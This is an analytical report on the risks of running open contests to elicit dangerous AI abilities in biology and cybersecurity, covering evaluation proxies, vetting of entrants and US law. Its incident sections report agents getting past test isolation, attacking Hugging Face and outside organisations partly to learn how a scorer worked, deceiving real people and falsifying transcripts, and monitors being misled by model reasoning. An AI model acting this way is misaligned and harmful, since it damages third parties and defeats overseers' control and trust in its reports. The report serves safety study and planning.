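The trial gives less support to the idea that a lack of hands-on skill stopped people. Growing cells takes considerable hands-on skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Assembling DNA proved much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice,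 and that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. If bad advice was much of the problem, newer models may already help novices more than the trial suggests. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and warn biosecurity professionals against counting on inexperience as a defence, since some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. The best way to test these claims would be a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models, but nobody has yet published one.

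VCT scores could hardly have predicted the trouble with DNA, because SecureBio deliberately excluded general molecular biology from VCT and tests it separately. A proxy can accurately measure the skill it covers and still miss the step where people fail. An organiser would do better to score several kinds of task and look at the weakest result than to rely on one good measure.

Results also depend heavily on whether the tasks are done on a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. (The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold.) The exception was a long written virology exercise, on which novices with and without models did about equally well. According to Scale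 AI, the researchers kept the study entirely digital to limit potential harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The comparison is rough because the two studies set different tasks, but it suggests that a computer-based contest, the only kind that could easily admit hundreds of teams, would overstate what novices could do in a laboratory.

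Evaluators of cyber abilities can check their proxies against real events. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mainly at turning known flaws into working attacks. It then found that the number of serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies the model, and 262% above it in May. This rise does not prove that the model was much better at finding flaws, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, which is heavily tested, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In biology, the equivalent check would be a record of real attempts to make weapons with a model's help, so evaluators there will have to keep judging their proxies mostly against other proxies.

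## Could running the contest itself cause harm?

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, even if nobody misuses the results. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed harm during the test as one of four hazards of such work, because testers often expose the model to the outside world. In one early test, evaluators had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues warned that if a test of whether a model could spread copies of itself were badly managed, the model might actually spread. In 2026, several cyber tests reached real organisations that were not involved in them.

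### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test built from real software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research systems. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Any contest with an automatic scorer gives agents a similar reason to act outside its limits.

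OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, code that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the activity. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

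AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance and the margin was narrow.

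### Faults in the set-up and in the models

| Test | Internet access | Other faults in the set-up | Faults in the models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Blocked, but agents got past the controls | Many agents had impossible tasks | Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task |
| Anthropic, tests built by Irregular | Open by mistake | Prompts said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look | Models discounted evidence that their targets were real, or attacked them anyway |
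| AISI, simulated networks | Open on purpose | Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody monitored the runs live | Agents tried to deceive real people, which nobody had asked them to do |

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To test those beliefs, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clues that its surroundings were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. AISI's faulty prompts don't fully explain its agents' behaviour either, because some went out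 of bounds even with all the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

A contest organiser can't retrain the models, but can correct flaws in the test set-up. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation alone is not a reliable safeguard, since OpenAI's agents got past it in the Hugging Face break-in.

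### How many runs might go wrong

Suppose 100 teams each make 10 runs. If AISI's overall rate held, about 82 of the 1,000 runs would contain unsanctioned actions (1,000 × 10 ÷ 122). The estimate changes greatly with the model and the test:

| Source of the rate | Runs that went wrong | Expected number in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 82 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 209 |
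| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 29 |
| AISI, the remaining five models | 0 of 44 | 0 |
| Anthropic's first review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.04 |

Anthropic's rate is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while AISI also counted lesser actions, such as misusing outside accounts. Anthropic's run count also includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, many of which may never have been connected.

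An ordinary contest may have a lower rate than AISI found, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. A contest on models with these safeguards would therefore probably be safer, but refusals would hide much of what the models could do.

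The 10 runs were not independent either. Most of the trouble came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. There might be no such activity in a contest, or a great deal of it at once.

On the other hand, a prize could make harm more likely. Anthropic observes that cyber tests already favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and contestants would design their harnesses to encourage both. At NeuroGrid, 0ca did well largely by telling agents to continue whenever they stopped early. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents stopped its attack on its own after working out that the target was real, and a harness like 0ca's might have told it to continue.

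Newer models seem to behave better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. For a contest of 1,000 runs to have less than a 10% chance of any such action, the rate would have to be no more than about one in 9,500 runs.

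### What organisers can do, and what it costs entrants

Organisers could **host every run**, which would let them apply the same controls to everyone. In Palisade's contests, teams ran their own agents, so the organisers could not have stopped one that strayed. By AISI's figures, the computing for 1,000 long runs of Claude Opus 4.6 would cost only about $85,000. But entrants would have to hand over a harness that works without them, which rules out human steering and private hardware. Handing it over may also put off companies that want to keep their product secret. Some entries with good ideas would lose because their software crashed, as happened in the AI Cyber Challenge.

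A single mistake by the host can also affect every entrant. The news site ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular operated the test environments involved in Anthropic's first three incidents, in a breach by a Meta model, and in another breach by OpenAI models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside testers give an agent no internet access by default and limit its outside connections to the model itself. It also recommends that they check this isolation before every evaluation, partly by having the model try to escape under close human supervision. The Hugging Face case suggests that organisers should also isolate runs from one another, both for safety and because agents that share answers make the scores unreliable.

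On a sealed network, entrants could no longer let an agent search the web, download tools or call outside services, so they would have to guess in advance what it might need. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. A score from a sealed network is therefore likely to understate what the same harness could do outside it.

Agents are more likely to look for forbidden routes when the permitted one is blocked, so organisers can reduce the risk by setting solvable tasks and stating clear limits. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. In an open contest, entrants would have to accept a fixed passage in their prompts stating these limits. The organiser would also have to give up tasks that nobody has solved,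 unless there is another way to show that a solution exists. This would exclude many real software flaws, including some that could reveal an ability beyond that of the people setting the tasks.

**Logging everything and stopping runs that stray** can limit harm, but logs do little good if nobody reads them in time. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for three days, since 25 July, when its general security monitoring raised the alarm. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

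The monitor therefore has to watch the agent as it works and be able to end the run. It shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so organisers should keep records that agents can't alter.

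Even a monitor with a 99% chance of stopping each of the 82 bad runs before it did anything outside the contest would have about a 56% chance of missing at least one, assuming the failures were independent. A stricter monitor would end more legitimate runs and would be most likely to stop agents trying something unusual, which is what an elicitation contest is meant to find. Entrants would also have to let the organiser see their methods and the model's reasoning.

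### Orders and experiments in biology

In a biological or chemical contest, physical harm would come from materials that people or agents ordered, or from laboratory work. Shevlane and colleagues mention that OpenAI and its testers checked whether GPT-4 could purchase certain chemical compounds. An agent with a working payment account may place a real order during such a test. SecureBio's tasks on designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot do no physical harm as long as the answers stay in a file, but they would become much more dangerous if the organiser connected the agent to a DNA supplier and a working robot.

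An organiser could replace the supplier with a mock website that records orders and ships nothing. Entrants could still show that their agent can place an order, but not that a real company would accept it. Real laboratory work could take place only on the organiser's premises with harmless materials, as in the novice trial of 2025. This would limit the number of entrants and what they could try.

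The organiser would have less control over what entrants did elsewhere. If the organiser withheld marks on sensitive questions, an entrant would have a reason to test an answer in a laboratory. The rules could forbid this, much as iGEM forbids work with the most dangerous microbes, but network monitoring would not detect a breach, and switching off a machine would not stop an accidental infection.

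Lending out models without safeguards also requires close supervision. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. This is evidence of exposure rather than harm, but it happened at a company that had built the filters and had strong reasons to use them.

### How developers responded

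Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found suspicious transcripts. By 31 August it had resumed its own evaluations and those run by outside testers, with new practices in place. It has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices. A contest using one of those models could have lost access for several weeks partway through. The practices do not apply to customers using guarded models, so an organiser could avoid them by choosing one, but it would refuse more requests.

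AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that it would review how it agrees limits with outside testers, how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it sets the conditions for stopping a test. After the Hugging Face investigation, it promised more isolated test environments and far more computing power for monitoring models' reasoning.

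METR will investigate Anthropic's four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and staff. Irregular plans a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely but gave no publication date, according to The Record. The Record also quotes a critic, Woodward, who said of Irregular's statement on the incidents that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". A contest organiser who hired a company like Irregular would need to inspect the test environment independently, no matter who was legally liable if it failed.

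## Who should be let in, and what does vetting cost?

Nobody running the cyber tests of 2026 meant to cause harm, but a contest on hazardous abilities could attract someone who does. Organisers can screen applicants, using checks that range from a short form to a government investigation that takes about eight months. Every check also turns away or deters some honest people, who may have the skills the organisers are looking for.

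### What existing programmes check

AI companies require little of people who apply to their bounties for breaking safeguards. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name, affiliation and experience. They must already have a ChatGPT account, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Applicants to Anthropic's programme fill in a form, and Anthropic invites the successful ones through HackerOne. They then open a Claude account with an email address tied to their HackerOne profile, which should make it easy to link the account's activity to the applicant. Entrants may say publicly that they are taking part, but may not reveal the test questions or name other participants. Neither company's published rules mention a criminal-record check.

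Light checks suit these bounties because successful applicants get little that a paying customer lacks. They mainly gain a list of questions, and the model still has its safeguards. An elicitation contest on a helpful-only model would give entrants far more, so the organiser would need to know more about them.

AI companies already ask applicants for more information before giving them access to specialised or less restricted models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme that gives qualified developers of biological defences worldwide free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. The first users include a company that screens DNA orders. OpenAI separately offers the model to selected US government and allied bodies. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* requires applicants to explain who is involved, what they plan to do,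 when and where they will do it, and how they will manage biosecurity and control access to the model. OpenAI does not give rejected applicants detailed feedback, but they may revise their proposal and reapply.

Most of that form would not help a contest organiser. OpenAI can compare projects and ask whether each is useful and defensive, but contest entrants all have the same project, to get the highest score, so the organiser would have to judge the people instead.

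Access to the strongest cyber models depends more on who the user is. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to technology and security companies it had picked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as the first AI company to release a new model this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then announced that a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, and that more defenders would get them later through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the group includes people with different ideas about elicitation.

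These limits would affect any contest that used Astra. OpenAI notes that it measured Astra's published results for writing attacks with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version, so entrants with ordinary accounts would be using a weaker system. The model also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Some entrants might fall into that group, because repeated attempts to draw out attacks could look like misuse.

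### The check for people who handle dangerous pathogens

The United States has a stricter check for anyone who wants access to certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a registered laboratory must first confirm that the person has a legitimate need for access. The applicant then sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the sources its analysts search, including criminal, immigration and mental health records, information on terrorism and the bureau's classified databases.

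The analysts check for specific legal grounds for refusal, including illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Someone who has used cannabis in the past year can fail even if their state allows it. Approval lasts for up to three years, and in 2024 the FBI was continuously monitoring about 10,700 people for new arrests and other warning signs.

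The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) is the most recent official account of how long the assessment takes. It found that the FBI usually finished in 45 days or less, although gathering one applicant's court or medical records could take up to six months. In late 2003, a staff of nine could complete about 500 assessments a month, so 2,000 contest applicants would have taken them about four months. Paperwork caused further delays, because 41% of the first 9,720 applications arrived with missing or unusable information.

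A contest organiser probably could not order this assessment for people who would only use an AI model, because it exists for people who need access to the pathogens themselves. The organiser could copy parts of it, but would not have the FBI's databases. Chemistry no longer has a comparable federal check to copy. The programme that vetted staff at high-risk chemical facilities ended when its legal authority expired in July 2023, according to Legis1's summary of a report by the congressional watchdog GAO.

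### Security clearances

A security clearance, which lets someone see government secrets, involves a broader look at their life. The Inspector General wrote in 2005 that an investigation for Top Secret access covered the previous seven years, checked records on the applicant's spouse or partner, and included interviews with references and former spouses.

It also takes much longer. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reports that applicants from industry now wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gives lower official figures of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, but these exclude the slowest tenth of cases and are not limited to industry.

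A Top Secret clearance can take longer to get than a bounty stays on one model. Someone who applied in April 2026, when OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 bounty, could expect to wait eight months, until December. By September, OpenAI had moved the bounty to GPT-5.6 and announced Astra.

An organiser could avoid the wait by recruiting people who already hold clearances. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* reports that the US defence department now takes about two days to accept someone who has already passed vetting for another post there. But this would limit the contest to people who have worked for the government or its contractors. USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for contractors, says that people can apply for a clearance only if an agency or approved contractor sponsors them.

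A clearance also does not replace the pathogen check. In 2003 the defence department asked to exempt 400 people who already had clearances, and the FBI refused because the law did not allow it. The Inspector General found that the pathogen check covered some databases that clearance investigators did not routinely search, including one used to look for links to known terrorists.

### How many harmful entrants get through

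Suppose 2,000 people apply to a contest and two of them mean harm. The organiser's screening stops 95% of malicious applicants and rejects 20% of honest ones.

expected harmful entrants = 2 × 0.05 = 0.1

honest applicants lost = 1,998 × 0.20 ≈ 400

Screening therefore keeps out an average of 1.9 harmful people and 400 honest ones. This is worthwhile if keeping out one harmful person is worth losing about 210 honest applicants (400 ÷ 1.9). Screening probably isn't worthwhile for a contest on prepared hacking exercises, because a malicious entrant would learn little that isn't already public. It could easily be worthwhile when a contest gives entrants access to a helpful-only model and asks about pathogens.

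The organiser could estimate the 20% by re-checking a sample of rejected applicants. The expected 0.1 harmful entrants is much harder to check. It depends on how many applicants mean harm and how many of those the screening stops, and nobody knows either number. People who mean harm do not say so, and someone who gets in may do nothing suspicious for years. The table shows the chance that at least one harmful person gets in, if each has the same independent chance of being stopped.

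| Applicants who mean harm | Screening stops 95% | Screening stops 80% | Screening stops 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 75% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |

Two decades of background checks for access to pathogens do not show which column is realistic, because nobody knows how many of the people who passed were dangerous. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and classed 500 people, or about 0.6%, as restricted. The Federal Select Agent Program denied access to 18 people in 2024, when 8,902 assessments were active. But a restricted person has a disqualifying record and may never have meant any harm. Of the first 72 people the FBI restricted, more than 50 had felony convictions, one was an agent of a foreign power and none had failed on terrorism grounds.

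An open call would probably have a failure rate above 0.6%, because it would bring in more people with disqualifying records, most of them harmless. The applicants counted in that figure already had a laboratory willing to vouch for them, and people who knew they would fail had little reason to apply. If the same rate did hold for an open call, careful screening would exclude about 11 honest applicants, compared with 400 at a 20% rate.

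The average can also make the danger look smaller than it is. With two harmful applicants and 95% screening, about nine contests in ten would admit nobody harmful, and the screening would appear to work perfectly. In the tenth, someone might leave with a method the organiser could never get back. An organiser who holds one or two contests cannot spread that loss the way an insurer spreads a rare loss over thousands of policies. The harmful applicants who get through are also unlikely to be typical. A hostile government can supply an agent with a clean record and a convincing career, so the 5% whom the screening misses may include the most capable.

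Screening for bad intentions also does not prevent carelessness. If each of the 1,598 honest people admitted had a 0.1% chance of accidentally leaking something hazardous, the chance of at least one leak would be about 80%. With 30 entrants it would be about 3%. An organiser worried about leaks might therefore reduce the risk more by admitting fewer people than by investigating each one more thoroughly.

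### Which honest people are lost

Losing 400 honest applicants at random would do a contest little harm, since 1,598 would remain. Screening by credentials does more harm because the people it removes have something in common, and they may be the ones with unusual ideas.

The earlier contests suggest that elicitation skill does not depend on belonging to a well-known institution. Imperturbable and 0ca both did well competing alone, and a reviewer who knew only their affiliations would have had little reason to choose either.

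Suppose a quarter of the honest applicants to a contest have no institutional affiliation, including all four people who could find the winning method. If the organiser rejected 20% of honest applicants at random, the chance of rejecting all four would be about 0.2% (0.2⁴). If the organiser instead admitted everyone with an affiliation and rejected 80% of honest applicants without one, the overall rejection rate would still be 20%, but the chance of rejecting all four would be about 41% (0.8⁴).

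The pathogen rules could also exclude skilled people for reasons that have little to do with biology. They would bar a hacker with an old felony conviction, for example. Applicants can appeal, and by January 2005 the FBI had reversed 6 of the 20 challenged decisions, but an appeal could easily take longer than a contest.

In biology, though, there is a good case for selecting entrants by their credentials. Entrants who are good at prompting may not notice the kind of errors that SecureBio's specialists found in GPT-5.5's answers. A virologist who could spot them may never see a jailbreaking contest announced on a hacking site, and may not enter even after seeing it. Organisers would do better to approach specialists through their laboratories. In 2024, the United States had 230 organisations registered to work with select agents. Many of their staff had already passed the FBI's check, although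 those cleared included cleaners and computer staff as well as scientists.

Teams could combine the two kinds of skill, with specialists judging the answers and others building the harness. Organisers could also postpone the strict checks by letting anyone compete on harmless tasks and vetting only the best 20 before the hazardous ones. Wrongly rejecting 20% of those finalists would exclude four people instead of 400. But the people who do best on the harmless tasks may not be the best at the hazardous ones, particularly if the harmless tasks require no biology.

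### Limits on nationality

Both government checks exclude many foreigners. Applicants for the pathogen check must be in the United States with a valid visa or permanent residence, and a work permit alone is not enough. Citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism cannot pass unless they are permanent residents. US security clearances normally go only to citizens. Export law may also restrict foreign entrants.

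A contest limited to US citizens would lose a lot of talent. CAI, the best AI agent at Cyber Apocalypse, came from a Spanish company, so such a contest would probably have missed its result. The Rosalind scheme is open to qualified applicants worldwide, so OpenAI evidently thinks it can vet at least some foreign applicants well enough to give them access to a specialised biology model.

An organiser may still have practical reasons to limit nationality, since it is harder to check records and enforce confidentiality agreements abroad. But nationality is a poor guide to any one person's intentions, and a rule admitting only US citizens would not have excluded the American scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks.

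### The 2001 anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed their investigation, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that the scientific evidence could not by itself show where the anthrax came from.

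If the FBI was right, the attacker was Ivins, an insider whose job gave him access to the pathogen. CBS News' *Panel* reports that a panel made up mostly of psychiatrists later examined how he had passed vetting, and concluded that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if investigators had known about it. He left it off his annual medical forms. He named a psychiatrist on other forms, but investigators never interviewed her or read her records. Near the end of his career, many colleagues saw his condition getting worse and did not report it.

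The Army said he received a clearance in September 2004, but the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that he needed a Secret clearance to start work in 1980. Either way, he had worked at the laboratory for two decades when the letters were mailed.

The FBI's pathogen check, which began in 2003, might not have stopped Ivins either. Its rules disqualify people with a history of psychiatric treatment only if a court or similar body has ruled on their mental condition or an institution has committed them. Ivins kept his access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks until November 2007, four years after the checks became compulsory. Better screening questions might not solve the problem, because no member of the panel believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

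US laboratories now rely less on a single check at the start. For the most dangerous select agents, CDC guidance asks them to assess people's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Staff also receive briefings on insider threats. A contest organiser would struggle to do the same, because entrants often work alone at home, where no colleague would notice a change in their behaviour. Excluding an entrant later would also be less effective than taking away a laboratory worker's keys, because the entrant would keep what they had learned.

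The organiser's own staff need at least as much vetting as the entrants, because a judge sees the questions, the reference answers and every successful method, while an entrant may know only one successful method.

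## Which laws could organisers and entrants break?

People who pass every vetting check can still break the law, because some rules on hazardous information depend little on intent. Honest organisers and entrants face little risk from the main weapons offences as long as their work stays on computers. They face more risk from export controls, nuclear secrecy law and hacking law, though entrants' most common problem is losing an account. No prosecution for testing an AI model in good faith is publicly known, but this is only mildly reassuring because few outsiders have run the kind of test that might lead to one.

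### Biological and chemical weapons

The main US offence is in section 175 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The section, reproduced in Justia's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), applies to anyone who "knowingly" develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It also covers anyone who attempts or conspires to do so, or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

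*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, published on govinfo, defines "for use as a weapon" as any purpose other than protection, bona fide research or another peaceful one. A lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that such purposes do not reasonably justify. Both offences apply in the United States. The main offence also applies abroad when an American commits it or is its victim, so an American organiser could not avoid it by moving the contest overseas.

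An entrant who only gets a model to write a plan has no biological agent or toxin, and a conspiracy requires an agreement to carry out the crime. A contest that produces only written plans therefore should not break section 175, unless someone involved intends to use one.

A laboratory round would be riskier, because good intentions are no defence to some of the related offences. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration can face up to five years in prison. Knowingly making or possessing the smallpox virus carries at least 25 years, and the only exception is for work by or under the authority of the US health secretary. The law's definition of the virus includes some derivatives, so an entrant could not safely assume that an altered version fell outside it.

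Section 229 of the same code forbids knowingly developing, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone else do so. A toxic chemical is not a weapon if the person intends it for a peaceful or protective purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. As in biology, designing a molecule on a computer falls well short of the offence, but anyone who made it for a prize would at least need a convincing explanation of the purpose and the amount.

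### Teaching someone to make a weapon

Section 842(p) of Title 18 is closer to what a contest does, because it concerns information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it outlaws teaching or distributing information on how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the offender intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

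An abridged edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* notes that courts have elsewhere read "distribution" to include email, and that they might apply the ban to advice on where to get ingredients. An organiser who sent entrants a winning method could therefore easily meet the first half of the offence. Having no violent intent, and not knowing of anyone else's, would normally protect the organiser.

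US courts can treat people as knowing something if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it, though carelessness is not enough for a conviction. Vetting helps an organiser legally only if someone acts on the results. An organiser who finds an entrant's threats of violence in a background check, sets the report aside and sends the method anyway would be in a much worse legal position than one who had never checked.

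### Hacking law

A central offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding one's authorised access, and obtaining information. Other parts of the Act deal with damage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access. It ruled that a police officer who searched a number-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database.

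By the same reasoning, a customer who asks a chatbot forbidden questions through an ordinary account probably commits no crime under the Act, but someone who steals a password to reach a helpful-only model plainly does. It is less clear whether a jailbreak is a crime, because courts have not decided whether a safeguard blocks access to part of a computer or only limits what the model will write.

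In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* says this formalised the department's long-standing informal position. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that the department will not prosecute most cases in which someone merely exceeded what a contract allowed. Legal News (2022) reports that prosecutors must consult a specialist section before bringing any charge under the CFAA, and that finding flaws to extort a device's owner does not count as good faith, even if the person calls it research.

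The policy suits a jailbreaking bounty better than an elicitation contest. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines good-faith research as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability". A way past a safeguard is arguably a flaw, but a model's ability to plan a virology experiment is not obviously one. The policy also only instructs federal prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil claims, so a company could still sue.

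### When a test reaches someone else's computer

Several agents broke into outside systems during the cyber evaluations of 2026. A model's developer can authorise people to attack the model, but not to attack someone else's server.

An entrant who uses an agent to attack an outside company commits an ordinary hacking offence. If the agent accesses an outside system without being directed to, criminal liability is much less certain, because the Act's central access offence requires intent and courts have not settled how to apply that to a person whose software acted unexpectedly. The case against the operator would be stronger if they saw what the agent was doing and let it continue. Live monitoring therefore improves safety but increases the organiser's legal risk, since an organiser who is watching cannot easily claim ignorance.

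The victim would probably find it easier to sue for negligence, which requires showing that a failure to take reasonable care caused harm, but not that anyone intended it. After the incidents of 2026, an organiser would struggle to argue that an agent's escape was unforeseeable. Contest rules can make entrants repay the organiser for such claims, but the victim never agreed to those rules and can still sue the organiser. Isolating the test would also reduce the risk of prosecution, because the Justice Department's definition of good faith requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public.

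### Export controls

US export rules apply to know-how as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use controlled items, such as certain pathogens and laboratory equipment. Emailing controlled technology abroad is an export. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", treated as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. Whether a licence is needed depends on the technology and the country.

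An organiser could therefore break the rules without sending anything overseas, for example by showing a judge on a student visa an accurate answer about producing a controlled pathogen. Only wilful violations are criminal, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, but the government can impose civil penalties on someone who did not know they needed a licence.

These controls do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A confidentiality agreement makes a hazardous contest safer, but it can also remove the contest's exemption for fundamental research. A contest confined to published textbook knowledge would avoid this problem but reveal little about a model's most worrying abilities.

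Similar export controls cover some tools for creating and delivering software attacks. They exempt information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, but sharing an agent to compete for an attack prize may not qualify. It is also unclear who the exporter is when a model in one country writes controlled technology for a user in another. It could be the developer who runs the system, the user who asks for the answer, or the organiser, who may have supplied the question.

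SecureBio, a professional evaluator, gives export controls as its example of the laws it follows "under advice from counsel". Unlike a large company, an entrant working alone usually cannot pay for such advice, so an organiser would have to get it for every entrant.

### Nuclear information

The strictest rule covers nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data or whether they ever saw a government secret, so lawyers often call such data "born secret". As written, it could include a correct design that a chatbot worked out from public physics, but no court has decided such a case.

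Under the Act, disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage carries a maximum of life in prison. Someone who discloses it without that intent, but with reason to believe it will be used in one of those ways, faces up to ten years. An organiser who passed an accurate weapon design to foreign entrants could struggle to avoid liability under the second standard, whatever the purpose of the contest.

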